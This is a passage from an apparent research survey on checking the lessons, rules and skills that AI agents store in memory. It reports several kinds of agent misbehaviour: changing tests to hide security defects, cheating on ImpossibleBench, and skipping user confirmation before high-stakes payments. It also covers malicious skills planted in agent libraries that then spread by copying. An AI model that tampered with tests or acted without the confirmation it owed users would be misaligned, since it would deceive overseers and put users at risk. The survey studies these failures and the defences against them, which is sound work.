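Suppose an agent chose the wrong one of two possible actions. A lesson that cuts the probability of the wrong action from 0.8 to 0.3 has a shift of 0.19 and passes. A lesson that raises it from 0.3 to 0.8 has the same shift but fails the direction test. The size test can also reject useful advice, since a lesson that cuts the probability from 0.7 to 0.4 has a shift of only 0.07.

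Yin and colleagues found that most of 2,785 candidate lessons barely changed the model's preferences, and that lessons about both good and bad decisions could shift those preferences in the wrong direction. They then tested the gate on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with the model Qwen3.5-27B. The agent built its store from 200 tasks and attempted 402 others.

| Lessons stored | Success |
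|---|---|
| None | 61.2% |
| All | 73.4% |
| Those that pass the size test | 74.9% |
| Those that pass both tests, bad decisions only | 83.8% |
| Those that pass both tests, good decisions only | 86.8% |
| Those that pass both tests | 96.3% |

The size test alone made no clear difference, and adding the direction test produced almost all of the gain. The full gate stored 41% fewer lessons than the version that kept everything. The best competing memory system reached 92.5%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Anchor scored 73.5, compared with 62.7 for the best competitor and 46.0 without memory.

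These results are impressive, but the gate tests less than the term "locally verified" might suggest. The model itself labels decisions as good or bad, and a wrong label reverses the direction test. Anchor never carries out the alternative action to see whether it works. In ALFWorld it scores only the first token of each action, usually the verb, so taking an apple and taking a mug get the same score. It also needs a list of possible actions and access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial providers do not offer.

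The travel-certificate lesson would probably pass. If the agent labels the rejected payment as a bad decision, the direction test requires the lesson to make immediate payment less likely, and advice to do other steps first does that. Anchor checks only one decision, so it would not detect the agent attempting the same payment two steps later.

### Testing what a rule predicts

That lesson implies a prediction that the system will accept the certificate once the steps are in the right order. Another attempt would show that it doesn't. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, make predictions of this kind the basis for admission. Their system writes each rule as

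condition and action ⇒ observable result.

One rule learned in the ALFWorld experiments was that an agent can cool an object with the fridge only if it is holding the object and standing at the open fridge. The agent formed the rule while handling bread in task 74 and found support for it with lettuce in task 76. When it had to cool a mug in task 79, it walked to the fridge first and finished in ten moves. An otherwise similar agent without learned rules tried to cool the mug from across the kitchen and ran out of moves.

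EvoBelief does not let the event that suggests a rule also confirm it. Before a rule can guide decisions in later tasks, it needs support from at least two tasks and two different objects, and at least one of those cases must be independent of any decision the rule influenced. Otherwise, the agent could follow its own advice and count the outcome as new evidence. Support can come from ordinary tasks or from experiments the agent runs to test the rule, with the criteria for success fixed beforehand. If a later case contradicts the rule, EvoBelief narrows, suspends or retires it.

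EvoBelief was compared on ALFWorld's 134 test tasks with an agent that used the same models without learned rules. When neither agent could look up past transitions, EvoBelief raised the success rate of Claude Haiku 4.5 from 42.5% to 66.4%, and that of GPT-5.4 from 44.8% to 76.1%. Its advantage over WorldEvolver, which also learns about its environment, was less certain. When both could look up past transitions, GPT-5.4 scored 76.9% with EvoBelief and 72.4% with WorldEvolver, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

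Gains were larger in environments built to contradict what a model expects. In MiniGrid, a grid of rooms with locked doors, the researchers secretly changed which key worked halfway through each series of 40 episodes. On layouts they had not used during development, EvoBelief succeeded in 69.6% of episodes, compared with 1.3% without learned rules. It retired the old rule about the key and found the new one. In a simulated reactor laboratory, it completed 10 of 12 standard tasks and 7 of 12 harder ones by discovering the numerical law needed. The other agents completed none.

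But the admission rule made little difference. When Wang and colleagues let EvoBelief act on a rule after its first supporting case, success in MiniGrid was 68.3%, compared with 69.6% for the full system on the same episodes. They report this difference, three episodes out of 240, as a null result. An action in MiniGrid always has the same effect in the same circumstances, so one good test is nearly as informative as two. Removing the experiments had a far larger effect, reducing success on another set of layouts from 79.2% to 0.4%.

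Two supporting cases may be too few when outcomes are random. If a task succeeds half the time whatever the agent does, a useless rule that predicts success has a one-in-four chance of being right twice in a row. Wang and colleagues say that such settings would need statistical tests instead of fixed counts. They also note that real experiments can be expensive or irreversible. For example, an agent cannot cancel a customer's booking just to see what happens.

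Correct predictions also don't show that an action is allowed. If the booking system accepted a prohibited certificate by mistake, the lesson "paying with a certificate works" would be true, and EvoBelief could confirm it repeatedly. EDV's reviewers can see the airline's rules and might reject the lesson.

### Good lessons in the wrong place

The bad lessons described so far were wrong about the tasks they came from. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) study lessons that were right for the original task but caused harm in another, in *The Memory Trap*. They gave agents 20 low-stakes coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user said something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions.

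The researchers then put that note at the start of a new session with a simulated high-stakes task, such as a large payment, where a careful agent would check with the user first. The table shows how often agents went ahead without asking in 100 everyday scenarios. In the transcript condition, the agent saw the original conversation instead of its note.

| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
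|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | under 1% | 34% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | under 1% | 23% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Liang and colleagues separate two causes. In write-time overgeneralisation, the note covers situations the original conversation did not justify. For example, Sonnet 4.6 wrote the note "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". In read-time overgeneralisation, the agent applies a memory beyond its stated limits. A transcript adds no new wording, so the harm in the transcript column comes entirely from how agents read it.

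A model judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction. Narrower wording gave little protection, since notes in the narrower part of the breadth scale led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest.

Other harmless conversations had similar effects. After users described being hurt by uncritical feedback, Opus 4.7's notes led it to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from 1%. After users asked for kindness, Sonnet 4.6 missed 29% of errors in their mathematics, up from 22%.

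In a third experiment, agents repaired outdated software tests. The code was correct and the agents couldn't edit it, so changing the test was the right fix. Later the researchers gave agents correct tests that had caught broken security checks and similar defects. Sonnet 5 altered the test to hide the defect in 82% of cases when it had its own notes, compared with 3% without memory and 1% with transcripts. On ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, notes from honest repairs raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%. Fable 5's rate barely changed, from 18% to 19%.

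The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures and loaded the memory automatically, whether or not it was relevant. These rates therefore don't predict how often the problem would occur in ordinary use, but the size of the effect is still worrying. The transcript results are one argument for not storing lessons, although transcripts were also harmful in the confirmation tests.

### Which checks would catch an overbroad lesson

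None of these papers ran EDV, Anchor or EvoBelief on such notes, but the way each gate works suggests what it would do.

EDV's reviewers could catch some write-time errors. They see the original task and are told to reject vague advice, so they might notice that permission to delete one file had become a rule about all actions. They might also accept the rule, since the advice was correct in every trajectory they read. Rejecting the broadest notes would not solve the read-time problem, because the narrower ones did so much harm.

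Anchor would probably admit the note. It tests the note by replaying the clean-up chore, the one situation where the lesson is certain to fit. Proceeding without another question was the right decision in that chore, and the note makes that decision more likely.

EvoBelief has the best protection against misuse of a stored rule. A program checks whether the current situation meets the rule's conditions, and the model that proposes actions never receives the rule's text, so it can't interpret it too broadly. For example, a rule supported only by deletions of unused files would not apply to a payment. The check works only if the program can recognise the relevant conditions, and it may not cover a user's wish to be left alone, which is not a prediction about the environment.

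EvoBelief would have more trouble with test repair. The rule "if the code is frozen and a test fails, changing the test makes it pass" is true whether the test is outdated or has caught a security flaw. The rule's predictions would all succeed, but an agent following it would hide the flaw unless the rule also required evidence that the test was outdated.

A developer could use Liang and colleagues' experiment as an admission test by trying each new lesson on tasks where it should have no effect. If a note causes unsafe actions 79% of the time, three independent trials have a 99% chance of exposing it, but at Fable 5's rate of 5%, a developer would need about 60 trials for a 95% chance. The developer would also have to think of the right tasks, and few people reviewing a note about deleting old files would think to test it on a payment.

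## Checking skills before they join a library

An agent can test a skill more directly than a fact or a lesson, by using it and seeing whether it works. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, built this test into an agent that played the video game Minecraft. The agent chose a task, such as making a stone shovel, and GPT-4 wrote a program to do it. After each run, a second instance of GPT-4 received a description of the agent's situation and judged whether the task was complete. If it was, the agent stored the program in a library for use in later tasks. If not, GPT-4 revised the program, and after four failed rounds the agent moved on to another task.

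Removing this check cut the number of different items the agent found by 73%. The check also determined when the agent started a new task, so its effect on the library explains only part of that loss. The library mainly saved time. On four new tasks in a fresh world, the agent nearly always succeeded with or without its library, but it needed an average of 18 to 21 rounds of prompting with the library and 26 to 36 without it. The check sometimes failed. For example, it did not recognise spider string as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider, and a mistake like that keeps a good program out of the library.

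Voyager tested each program only on the task it was written for. A program can pass that test and still make the agent worse at other tasks.

### Three kinds of harm

Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, study this problem in an agent whose skills are short written instructions, each with a name, a condition for using it and some guidance. After each round of tasks, an LLM writes new skills from the agent's trajectories. Every skill in the library then goes into the prompt for every later task. The effect of adding a set of skills *A* to a library *M* is

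gain = *R*(*M* with *A*) − *R*(*M*),

where *R* is the agent's success rate on tasks it did not learn from.

In individual contamination, a single skill has a negative gain. In combinatorial contamination, skills that are harmless alone have a negative gain together. Systemic contamination affects the whole library. Success rises until the library reaches a certain size, then falls as it grows further.

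An invented example shows how two harmless skills can conflict. One tells a coding agent to edit a copy of the project in a temporary folder and copy the result back at the end. The other tells it to delete temporary folders as soon as the tests pass. With both skills, the agent may delete its work before copying it back. On 20 tasks, the results might be:

| Skills in the prompt | Tasks completed | Gain |
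|---|---|---|
| Neither | 12 | – |
| Edit a copy | 13 | +5 points |
| Delete temporary folders | 12 | 0 |
| Both | 7 | −25 points |

A check that tested each skill alone would admit both. Testing every pair soon becomes impractical as a library grows, since the 179 skills that Shang and colleagues' agent eventually collected form 15,931 pairs.

An average can also hide harm from a single skill. *Not All Skills Help* (2026) describes skills that help on some tasks and hurt on others, so the two effects cancel out in the average. Its method splits such a skill into versions with narrower conditions and keeps the new versions only if the library's pass rate does not fall.

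A library can become harder to use as it grows even if every skill in it is sound, although Shang and colleagues treat systemic contamination as the result of the other two kinds. *Skill++* (2026) finds that when agents search their library for relevant skills, most selection errors occur because a similar new skill displaces the right one or because generic and redundant skills crowd the available places. Rewriting the descriptions of new skills to distinguish them from old ones nearly eliminated the displacement and halved the crowding.

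### How the gate works

Shang and colleagues propose pre-commit gating, which means testing a skill before it can influence the agent. Their gate, Verifier-as-Gatekeeper (VaG), holds each new skill where the agent cannot see it and then applies four checks:

1. A program checks that the skill has the required fields in the right format.
2. The agent attempts 14 held-out tasks with its current library, then again with the skill added. The skill passes if the success rate does not fall.
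3. An LLM looks for invented facts, contradictions with existing skills and unsafe advice.
4. The gate builds a set from the skills that remain. It adds whichever skill most improves success on the 14 tasks, then repeats until no other skill improves it further.

Only skills in the final set enter the prompt, so the agent never draws on a rejected skill when it writes new skills. In the example above, the gate would first admit the skill for editing a copy, then reject the other because adding it reduces success.

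A replay of fourteen tasks is a noisy test. If the agent attempted each task three times with a 50% chance of success per attempt, a skill with no effect would fail the replay 46% of the time. A skill that lowered the chance of success to 45% would pass 36% of the time, giving an odds factor of 0.67. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which would reduce the noise somewhat, but a replay of this size will still miss many slightly harmful skills.

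### Results with and without the gate

The researchers used Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of difficult tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. They set aside 50 tasks for learning, 14 for the gate and 25 for a final test. The agent ran on the model Hy3 and went through the 50 learning tasks five times. With three handwritten skills and no learning, it completed 46% of them.

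| Round | Success, all skills stored | Skills | Success with VaG | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 35 | 52% | 5 |
| 2 | 60% | 68 | 58% | 15 |
| 3 | 62% | 105 | 62% | 25 |
| 4 | 52% | 141 | 68% | 30 |
| 5 | 50% | 179 | 72% | 37 |

Without a check on new skills, the agent gained 14 points and then lost 12 of them. With the check, it improved every round and finished 22 points ahead.

Chance is unlikely to explain that final gap, but the decline without a gate is less certain. The decline is six tasks out of 50, and the paper reports only one series of rounds for each policy. The breakdown by difficulty also implies 62% in round two and 60% in round three, the reverse of the headline figures, so it isn't clear when performance peaked. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that the confidence intervals overlap in the middle rounds but argue that 50 tasks could not produce such different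 trends by chance. Repeating the whole series would test this better.

The gate's measurements probably overstated the improvement. With three runs of 14 tasks, the smallest measurable gain is one attempt in 42, or 2.4 percentage points. VaG added ten skills in round two. If each had to beat the previous measurement, measured success on the 14 tasks must have risen by at least 24 points, while success on the learning tasks rose by 6.

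Because the agent repeated the same 50 tasks, some of its improvement may also come from skills that fit only those tasks. On the 25 test tasks, the final VaG library raised Hy3's score from 32% to 44%, a gain of three tasks. It also helped four other models complete two to four more tasks each. The paper gives no test result for the ungated library, so it doesn't show whether the gate helps on new tasks of this kind.

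On InterCode, a set of 200 short tasks that mostly need a single command, the agent completed 57.5% with the handwritten skills, 65.5% with the ungated library and 69.0% with VaG's library. The gap between the two learned libraries is small enough to be chance. Even after its supposed collapse, the ungated library helped the agent complete more tasks than the handwritten skills did.

A large skill library doesn't always hurt performance. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), agents that kept every skill did 2.1% better on average than agents without skills, and one of their libraries reached 312 entries.

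### Which checks matter, and what they cost

Shang and colleagues removed one check at a time and measured success in the fifth round:

| Version | Success | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Full gate | 72% | 37 |
| No format check | 70% | 37 |
| No LLM review | 68% | 40 |
| No joint selection | 64% | 58 |
| No single-skill replay | 62% | 45 |

The two checks that measure the agent's performance made the most difference, although the largest drop was only five tasks. Without joint selection, the agent had 21 more skills and did worse. Combinatorial contamination could explain this, but so could a longer prompt. The researchers say that each check catches largely different skills, but these figures don't show which skills each check rejected.

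No LLM judges the result of the replay, but the agent itself runs on an LLM. The paper's claim that the replay needs no LLM calls, which it gives as one reason the gate is cheap, is therefore true only of the judging. At about 0.8 million tokens per attempt, testing one skill once on the 14 tasks takes about 11 million tokens. The ungated agent wrote about 35 skills per round, and testing that many would take about 390 million tokens, more than three times as many as the round's 150 attempts at the learning tasks.

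Joint selection adds at most 14 tests per round for 15 candidates, by the paper's count. That is enough to try each candidate once in a fixed order, but finding the best remaining candidate at every step could take 105 tests.

Later tasks use fewer tokens when the library is smaller. In round five, an attempt took 0.94 million tokens with VaG and 1.19 million without a gate. At that rate, the agent would need about 1,600 more attempts to save as many tokens as one round of single-skill tests uses. A busy agent might make that many, but better performance is the stronger reason to use the gate.

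### Removing bad skills later

If a bad skill gets into the library, deleting it may not be enough. The LLM writes new skills with the existing ones in its prompt, so faulty advice can pass into later skills that never mention the original. Shang and colleagues describe this contamination as "structurally irreversible". In one case, a skill for resolving conflicts in git, a program that tracks changes to code, led to further skills for combining versions of a project. After the researchers removed the original, the agent still failed four of seven git tasks. They don't say how many it would have failed without any git skills.

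To measure the effect, they took the ungated library from round five and removed eight skills they had identified as harmful sources. They then removed all the descendants of those skills.

| Library | Success |
|---|---|
| Ungated, round three | 62.3% |
| Ungated, round five | 50.0% |
| Harmful sources removed | 51.7% |
| Sources and all descendants removed | 56.7% |

Removing the sources recovered only 1.7 of the 12.3 points lost. Removing the descendants as well recovered another 5.0, leaving the agent 5.6 points below its peak. Shang and colleagues conclude that no later operation can restore the earlier performance.

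That conclusion goes too far, because an operator who had saved the round-three library could load it again and expect the round-three success rate. The LLM's weights never change, so apart from chance the agent's performance depends on the skills in its prompt. NELL's reviewers did something similar when they deleted everything a category had gained after a chosen iteration. Reloading an old library also removes any good skills added since.

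Removing all descendants has a similar drawback, since many of them may be good. The paper defines a descendant as any skill that the LLM wrote while the original was in its prompt, and every skill was in every prompt. A harmful skill from round one therefore has 144 descendants, which is every skill from the later rounds, and one from round three has 74.

The paper also claims that removing a skill with its descendants always works better than removing the skill alone, if at least one descendant inherited the flaw. But suppose the descendants are two bad skills that together lower the agent's score by 3 points and twenty good ones that together raise it by 5. Removing them all would leave the agent 2 points worse off than removing only the original skill.

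The missing 5.6 points may not be permanent damage. They amount to about three tasks, and could come from lost good skills, unidentified harmful skills, or chance. The paper also doesn't report what would happen if the researchers removed the same number of skills at random. If that worked equally well, the problem would be the library's size rather than the skills' descent.

Tracing every skill descended from a bad one would probably make the harm reversible, but it would take work. The system would have to record which skills were in the prompt whenever it wrote a new one. This is easy to set up in advance, and without it the links between skills can't be reconstructed later. With these records, an operator could retest the descendants and keep the good ones, or rewrite them from the original trajectories, although the bad skill may have influenced those too.

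Removing skills later is still useful. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) reports that without regular pruning and merging, the AutoRefine agent's score on a travel-planning benchmark fell from 35.6% to 31.1% and its library grew 4.5 times larger. The system in *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes a skill once the evidence of harm is strong, then rejects new candidates that resemble it. That would keep out close copies but would not find skills already in the library that were derived from the removed one. In *Closing the Feedback Loop*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deactivate failed rules instead of deleting them, and keep the evidence against each one so that the agent can avoid proposing it again.

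These methods depend on a reliable judge of success, as does the usefulness rule that Xiong and colleagues tested. *Beyond Gain* (2026) points out that a judge biased towards passing failed attempts can keep harmful skills from being removed without anyone noticing.

### Copies that outlast the original

In Shang and colleagues' experiment, it is hard to tell which later skills inherited a flaw. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) could identify the copies in *EVOMAL* because they planted recognisable malicious skills in the libraries of coding agents, which write new skills by imitating ones they retrieve. Depending on the model, the agents stored a new skill containing the harmful code on 20% to 42% of tasks. After the researchers removed the planted skills, the agents' own copies kept spreading with three of the six models. In the worst case, the agent still wrote skills containing the harmful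 code on 68% of tasks in the fifth round.

Wu and colleagues explain this with the kind of model that epidemiologists use for infections. The average number of new flawed skills that each existing one produces per round is

ρ = *c* × *q* × φ,

where *c* is the chance that the agent copies the flaw after retrieving the skill, *q* is how many times it retrieves the skill per round, and φ is the share of new skills that stay in the library. If ρ is below 1, the flaw dies out. If it is above 1, the flaw can persist. For example, let *c* and φ both be 0.5. If the agent retrieves each flawed skill three times per round, ρ is 0.75, and 100 flawed skills shrink to about 24 after five rounds. If it retrieves each one five times, ρ is 1.25 and they grow to about 305.

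A flaw in a widely useful skill is more dangerous than the same flaw in a specialised one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied the harmful code more readily than Gemma4, but its infection died out because its skills matched fewer later tasks. The formula wrongly predicted that the infection would persist, apparently because it ignores that copies compete for the same places in the prompt.

The spread of infections also depends on the replacement rate, the share of the library that new skills replace each round. In tests with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, infections did not grow at a replacement rate of 25%. At 50%, they levelled off at about 53% of tasks. At 75%, they reached 60% and were still rising when the experiment ended. Overwriting old entries therefore does not clean a library if the agent writing the replacements is copying the flaw.

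The planted skills included features that encouraged copying. Without those features, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reproduced the harmful code on 11% of tasks instead of 42%. Ordinary mistakes lack such features, so they may spread more slowly than the main results suggest.

One defence Wu and colleagues propose is to quarantine the agent's new skills, so that it cannot retrieve them until a curator approves them. This reduces *q* to zero for unapproved skills and stops them from spreading, but the agent can learn only as fast as the curator works. VaG also holds new skills back, but only the LLM review checks them for unsafe advice. The replays measure only task success, and a malicious skill can complete its task correctly.

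### Skills from people and skills from agents

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much human-reviewed skills help on 87 tasks, each with automated tests and a set of curated skills. Across 18 combinations of models and agent software, the skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Reviewers had rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference, so the average gain on ordinary work is probably smaller.

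With three of the combinations, the researchers also had agents write their own skills:

| Agent | No skills | Own skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agents did 8 to 12 points worse with their own skills than with none. Some papers report a much smaller loss of 1.3 points, including *SoK* (2026), which describes an earlier edition with different agents. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that later editions also changed some tasks, so results from different editions are not directly comparable.

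In this experiment, one agent session studied the task and wrote skills for it, with instructions not to solve it. A fresh session then attempted the task, with no check on the skills in between. Unlike the skills in Voyager and in Shang and colleagues' agent, these skills did not come from actual attempts, so the *SkillsBench* result does not show that agents can't learn useful skills from experience.

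Bad advice doesn't explain the whole loss either. Li and colleagues examined a small selection of trajectories with extreme results. In 10 of the 12 they checked from Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened its own skills, so they can't have misled it. If missing runs counted as failures, they could account for about one point of Codex's loss and three of Gemini's, which leaves most of both losses unexplained. With Claude Code, writing the skills could use up the attempt. In one case, the session that wrote them had already made a correct version of the required file, but the attempt ended before the solving session produced its own.

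When an agent did use its own skills, an error presented as fact could ruin the result. One skill gave millimetres as the unit for a 3D model file, and the agent calculated a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The curated skill included a warning against that assumption. However, the researchers later changed the test to accept the millimetre interpretation as well, so even this example isn't clear evidence of the problem.

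The agents' best result with their own skills was misleading for another reason. While studying a task about fixing a web page, the agent wrote a skill that named the page's faulty parts and listed every item the test would check. The skill worked perfectly on that task but would be of little use on any other. A gate like Voyager's, which tests a skill only on the task it came from, would admit it. VaG's replay on other tasks would probably show no benefit, so the joint selection would leave it out.

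Even the curated skills lowered performance on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. Some called for a complicated method where a simple one would have worked, and others led the agent to tools it couldn't debug. Tasks with one to three curated skills gained 18 to 19 points on average, compared with 10 points for tasks with four or more.

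## A coding-agent memory judged by people: GovMem

When several agents share a store, a claim that many of them repeat can look well confirmed even if they all took it from the same place. Qi, Xu and Li (2026), in *When Not to Write Memory*, propose a gate called GovMem for this problem. It estimates how much independent support a claim has and can send a doubtful entry to a person instead of storing or rejecting it. The researchers had people judge which candidates were safe to store. The gate did well in the first test, on material from the researchers' own project, but badly in the second, on records from outside coding agents.

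### From a trajectory to a decision

A program turns the agents' trajectories, which the paper calls traces, into candidate entries. Each candidate is a short claim that may be useful later, with links to the events or documents it is based on. It also records details about each observation, such as its source, the prompt the agent was following, the earlier event that led to it, and how far to trust it. The candidate's scope specifies the task, code repository, software version and environment in which the claim should hold.

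GovMem then handles the candidate in four steps:

1. It groups similar observations under one claim and keeps the details of their origin.
2. It estimates the claim's support. Observations that share a prompt, a tool, an earlier event or other context do not count as independent.
3. It looks for evidence against the claim and checks that the claim fits its stated scope.
4. It stores the claim, rejects it or sends it to a person.

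The paper uses "promotion" to mean storing a claim without human approval, and calls this version "dependency-aware promotion". It gives no formula or thresholds for the decision, so another developer could not rebuild the gate exactly.

One candidate memory from the researchers' project was the claim that reviewers working from the same prompt had identified the project's current blocker. If three reviewing agents had named the same problem, a gate that counts agents would find three supporters. A simpler policy in the study, which checked only sources and scope, stored the claim. GovMem treats reviewers with a shared prompt as dependent, so their agreement adds little support. It sent the claim to a person, which matched the human label of "needs review".

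GovMem was just as cautious with some good candidates. People considered the claim "Unique-source remains a strong baseline" safe to store, but GovMem sent it to a person too.

### Results on the researchers' own project

The first human test used 120 candidates from 79 traces and several project reports. People labelled a candidate safe only if the evidence supported it, the support was independent or verified, the scope was clear, and storing it would not mislead a future agent. They labelled 67 candidates safe and 53 unsafe. Some of the 53 only needed more checking, so an unsafe candidate is not necessarily false.

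The paper's main measures have different denominators:

- The false-promotion rate is the share of automatically stored entries that people did not consider safe.
- Review burden is the share of all candidates that the gate sends to a person.
- Direct recall is the share of safe candidates that the gate stores automatically.
- Actionable recall also counts safe candidates that the gate sends to a person.

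The published rates imply these counts:

| Policy | Stored automatically | Unsafe among them | Sent to a person | Safe entries stored, of 67 | Odds factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 120 | 53 | 0 | 67 | 1 |
| Source and scope checks | 105 | 39 | 5 | 66 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 72 | 7 | 45 | 65 | 0.14 |
| Review all correlated | 61 | 2 | 59 | 59 | 0.04 |
| GovMem | 31 | 1 | 83 | 30 | 0.04 |

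GovMem reduced the false-promotion rate from 0.371 (39 of 105) to 0.032 (1 of 31), but people had to review 83 of the 120 candidates, a review burden of 0.692. It directly promoted only 30 of the 67 safe candidates, a direct recall of 0.448. It sent the other 37 to people, so actionable recall was 1.

That perfect score assumes that reviewers approve every safe candidate and reject all 46 unsafe ones that GovMem sent them. If they approved a tenth of the unsafe ones, about five would get in, compared with the one that GovMem stored on its own.

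A much simpler rule, "review all correlated", sends every candidate without independent support to a person and applies the source and scope checks to the rest. It stored almost twice as many safe entries as GovMem and needed 24 fewer reviews, but it also stored one more unsafe entry. With numbers this small, a difference of one entry is no evidence that GovMem is safer. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that GovMem does not beat the simpler rule, though they argue that its detailed records may be useful for audits.

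The simple rule seems to work because independent support is a good predictor of whether a candidate is safe to store. Of 83 candidates, people considered 39 of the 46 independent ones safe, but only 6 of the 37 others. GovMem still sent 25 of the 46 independent candidates to people, and 23 of those were safe.

The researchers held out 35 of the 120 candidates, and GovMem's false-promotion rate on these was 0.111, compared with 0.032 overall. GovMem made only one false promotion in the whole test, so the 0.111 must mean one of nine stored entries. The remaining candidates produced 22 stored entries and no false promotions. If the one error had fallen at random among all 31 stored entries, it would have landed in the held-out group 29% of the time. The difference is therefore no sign that the gate does worse on new candidates, but nine entries are far too few to show that it does equally well.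 The researchers' 95% interval for the held-out rate runs from 0 to 0.375.

On synthetic data, GovMem had a similar false-promotion rate (0.040), a recall of 0.960 and a review burden of 0.151. The researchers built that benchmark around the signals GovMem uses. Real traces required more than four times as much human review.

### When the system has to detect copying itself

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, tested the "review all correlated" rule in simulated teams of six agents. Their version detected copies by similar wording, so it stopped word-for-word copies of false claims but usually stored a false claim if the second source had reworded it.

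Across all scenarios, the rule stored 12% to 33% of false candidates but only 5% to 13% of true ones, depending on the model. Its odds factor was above 2 with all four models, so false claims made up a larger share of what it stored than of the original candidates. The exact ratio depends on the mix of invented scenarios, and a true claim sent for review counts as not stored. Even so, the rule had looked nearly ideal on Qi and colleagues' data, and it did substantial harm here, where it had to infer copying from the text.

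When Li and colleagues also gave a similar rule perfect information about which source had copied which, it refused every copy, whether the claim was true or false. But counting sources can't detect when two independent sources are both wrong. When two independent sources supported a claim, the rule stored it in 95% of scenarios where it was false and 90% where it was true.

*Beyond Memory Majority* (2026) applies the same idea at retrieval by estimating how many independent sources conflicting entries come from. It combines records of each entry's origin with a model's estimate of which entries depend on each other, so it doesn't rely on wording alone.

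### What people rejected from outside coding agents

For an external test, Qi and colleagues used public trajectories from SWE-agent and OpenHands, two systems in which an LLM repairs software. In pilots with 200 candidates, labelled partly by software based on each task's outcome, GovMem stored 50 candidates without a false promotion and sent the other 150 to people.

The researchers then built a harder set of 361 candidates from the content of the same trajectories, after filtering out text that looked like boilerplate. They selected 133 for full human review, including 11 that had passed a gate that checked for signs of verification, and 72 that the dependency-aware policy had stored but an earlier analysis had flagged as suspicious.

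| Group | Candidates | Safe | Needs review | Rejected | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the verification gate | 11 | 0 | 0 | 11 | Standard tool output |
| Stored by the dependency-aware policy | 72 | 0 | 17 | 55 | Claims about failed or read-only patches |
| Borderline | 50 | 0 | 2 | 48 | File dumps or accounts of a single task |
| Total | 133 | 0 | 19 | 114 | |

The boilerplate that the verification gate accepted as evidence came largely from pytest, a program that runs tests on Python code. Pytest prints standard banners and warnings whether or not a test relates to the candidate. Suppose an agent claims that a program now handles empty files, and the trace contains a pytest banner. The banner shows that the agent started pytest, but not that any test used an empty file or that the tests passed.

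File dumps were listings of source code that the extraction program had turned into general advice, without evidence that the code worked or that the advice applied elsewhere. Debugging traces recorded failed edits, guesses about a bug's cause, and inspections in which the agent read files but changed nothing. Other entries described what an agent had tried on one issue, which would rarely help with another.

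Many of these entries, such as lists of files, may well be accurate. A gate like ConsistencyGate, which checks whether the source supports a statement, would probably not reject them.

Two reviewers labelled all 133 candidates separately before settling their differences. They agreed on 78, or 59%, compared with about 48% expected by chance. Most disagreements were about whether to reject a suspicious candidate or ask for more review, and the reviewers never both considered a candidate safe. The researchers resolved disputes by choosing the narrowest label that would not mislead an agent, so a more lenient panel might have approved a few candidates.

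The disagreement is also a problem for GovMem's design, which relies on people to handle most candidates. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed standard format for memory operations, relies on them even more. Its approval process shows a person how each proposed write would change the store and saves the write only if they approve. Neither design helps much if two careful reviewers would often decide differently.

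### Why the first result did not carry over

The quality of the candidates explains part of the difference. In the researchers' own project, more than half of the candidates were safe, so an odds factor of 0.04 was enough for a clean store. If only one candidate in a hundred were safe, about 80% of what the same gate admitted would be unsafe.

But the gate was also worse at rejecting bad candidates. In the first test, it stored 1 of 53 unsafe candidates, or 2%. From the external pool, it stored at least 72 unsafe candidates, and since the whole pool had only 361, that is at least 20% of the unsafe ones. This lower bound holds even though the researchers selected the 72 because they looked suspicious.

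The held-out test could not have revealed the problem because its candidates came from the same project as the rest. Several of the published examples are conclusions about the research itself, such as which baseline is strong, and some of the material came from written reports. The external candidates, by contrast, came from raw logs of software repairs. Because the material differs so much, the problem may lie as much in the program that extracts candidates as in the gate. Qi and colleagues call for better extraction before anyone claims that automatic storage works on outside traces.

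The 133 candidates don't show how often GovMem would be wrong on outside traces in general, because the researchers chose them for their likely impact. The other 228 have no final human label and may include safe entries. The 11 candidates that passed the verification gate are more informative, because they were all that it passed from the pool. None of the 11 was safe, but that result is compatible with a gate whose selections are safe up to about 24% of the time, which would still be far too low for automatic storage.

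A developer who wants to use such a gate should test it on a random sample from their own agents. GovMem's held-out test had nine stored entries, but the developer would need to check about 60 and find no bad ones to be 95% confident that fewer than one stored entry in twenty is bad.

### Whether the rejected entries would do harm

Qi and colleagues prepared 35 tasks to test whether bad entries change an agent's later judgments, but had not run them by publication. Li and colleagues' simulations give some idea of the risk from false claims. In them, an agent faced a question it could answer only from the shared store. When the store held one false claim and no competing true one, the agent repeated the false claim in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. When a true claim was also present, the agent gave the false answer alone in 15% of cases. An agent that can check other sources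 should do better.

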